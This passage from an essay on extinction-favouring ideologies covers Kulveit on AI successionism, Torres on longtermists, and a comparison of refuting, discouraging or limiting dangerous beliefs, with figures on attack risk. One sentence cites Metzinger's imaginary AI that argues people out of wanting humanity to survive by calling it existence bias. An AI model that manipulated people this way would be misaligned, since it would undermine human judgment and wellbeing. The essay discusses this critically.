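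Kulveit accepted that he should have used several examples, and said he had somewhat similar concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to cause doom. He defended the case study because readers tend not to see the point of a purely abstract account. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads seems to weaken almost any ideology. If so, his proposed defence has a serious problem, because a technique that weakens true and false beliefs alike may help someone resist pressure but cannot help her decide which beliefs to give up. Metzinger's imaginary AI uses the same technique against people who want humanity to survive, attributing their wish to existence bias.

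The explanation may also be wrong about what successionists feel. Another reader suggested that most of them never experience the fear or sadness Kulveit describes, because they have always assumed that progress is good. Moravec was cheerfully predicting our replacement in 1988, when few people felt much pressure to come to terms with advanced AI. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why an old idea might spread now, but nobody has shown that it is spreading. He expects the tensions to be strongest among people close to AI development. A survey might find more successionists there, but that could be because people who already like the idea of machine successors are more likely to take such jobs. To test his account, researchers would have to follow the same developers for years and see whether the uneasy ones became successionists more often than the rest.

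### Accusations in several directions

Émile Torres argues that some people who say they are fighting extinction actually favour it. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Some transhumanists and longtermists want above all to avoid final extinction, and hope that enhanced or digital "posthumans" will take over from *Homo sapiens*. Torres classes such views as pro-extinctionist because they favour a future in which our species no longer exists.

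The charge is fair against anyone who wants posthumans to displace people who would rather remain as they are. It is weaker against a transhumanist who only wants people to be free to enhance themselves, even if so many choose enhancement that the old species eventually disappears. In that case, nobody would have to die early, and parents could still have children who inherited the world. Many longtermists have also spent their careers trying to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which could kill billions of living people.

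Leslie could have accused Torres in turn. With some qualifications, Torres holds an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the harm of dying out. Torres would therefore see no tragedy in an extinction that everyone freely chose, an opinion Leslie regarded as a danger to survival. Torres answers that a catastrophe killing everyone would be almost unimaginably terrible, and that the suffering and deaths are reason enough to prevent it. Knutsson thinks people who care most about a vast, happy future may come to treat present violence as negligible.

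Anyone who wanted to discourage dangerous beliefs would have to decide whose accusations to accept. A committee of longtermists would probably discourage pessimism first, while one chosen by Torres might start with longtermism. Each could point to a real implication of the other side's theory, but neither has good evidence about how often people act on it.

### Refuting, discouraging and limiting

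| Response | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting the idea | The idea is mistaken and the people who hold it will listen | Time, and some publicity for the idea |
| Discouraging people from spreading it | Somebody can tell which ideas are dangerous, and fewer people will act on an idea if fewer hear of it | Distorted debate, loss of trust, and perhaps the neglect of a true idea |
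| Limiting what any believer could do | Someone can control the means of destruction | Money, surveillance, and delays to harmless research |

Refutation is most useful when the danger depends on what many people think. If most officials neglected prevention because they thought extinction would be no loss, persuading nine in ten of them would change most budgets. Refutation is less useful against potential attackers, because persuading nine in ten would still leave the tenth, who may be the least interested in arguments. Critics can also discover that they were wrong, since someone who sets out to refute Benatar has to read him and may find some of his arguments sound.

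Discouragement works without persuading anybody, so it is tempting when an idea is hard to refute. It is easiest to defend when a text praises violence or gives instructions for it, because readers lose little by never seeing such a text, and hardest when the text is an argument about whether life is good. Vollmer and colleagues tried to discourage both, but they treated calls for violence as unacceptable and only recommended restraint in writing about a bad future.

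Limiting access to destructive means does not require judging anyone's philosophical beliefs. A company that makes DNA to order can check every order for sequences from dangerous viruses, whether the customer is an efilist, a religious zealot or someone with a grudge. In the earlier example, 1,000 people had the means to cause extinction, one in 1,000 of them held a dangerous belief, and the chance of at least one attempt in a century was 10.4 per cent. Eliminating the belief would lower this to 9.5 per cent, while halving the number of people with the means would lower it to about 5.3 per cent. If one in ten of them held the belief, eliminating it would help more, lowering the chance from 66 to 9.5 per cent, while halving their number would lower it to 42 per cent. It is therefore most worth asking about the beliefs of people who control the most dangerous technologies.

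Such limits could also help prevent the careless replacement of humans by AI. A rule requiring developers to show they can control a system before releasing it would apply equally to successionists and to developers who fear a reckless competitor. But governments would have to enforce the rule for decades, and officials who saw little wrong with extinction might let it lapse. Somebody would still have to persuade them to keep enforcing it, and appealing to concern for people now alive would usually be enough.

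Limits on means are inappropriate for people who choose not to have children, because a government could remove that choice only by forcing them to become parents. Even if everyone stopped having children today, there would be several decades to persuade people to change their minds.
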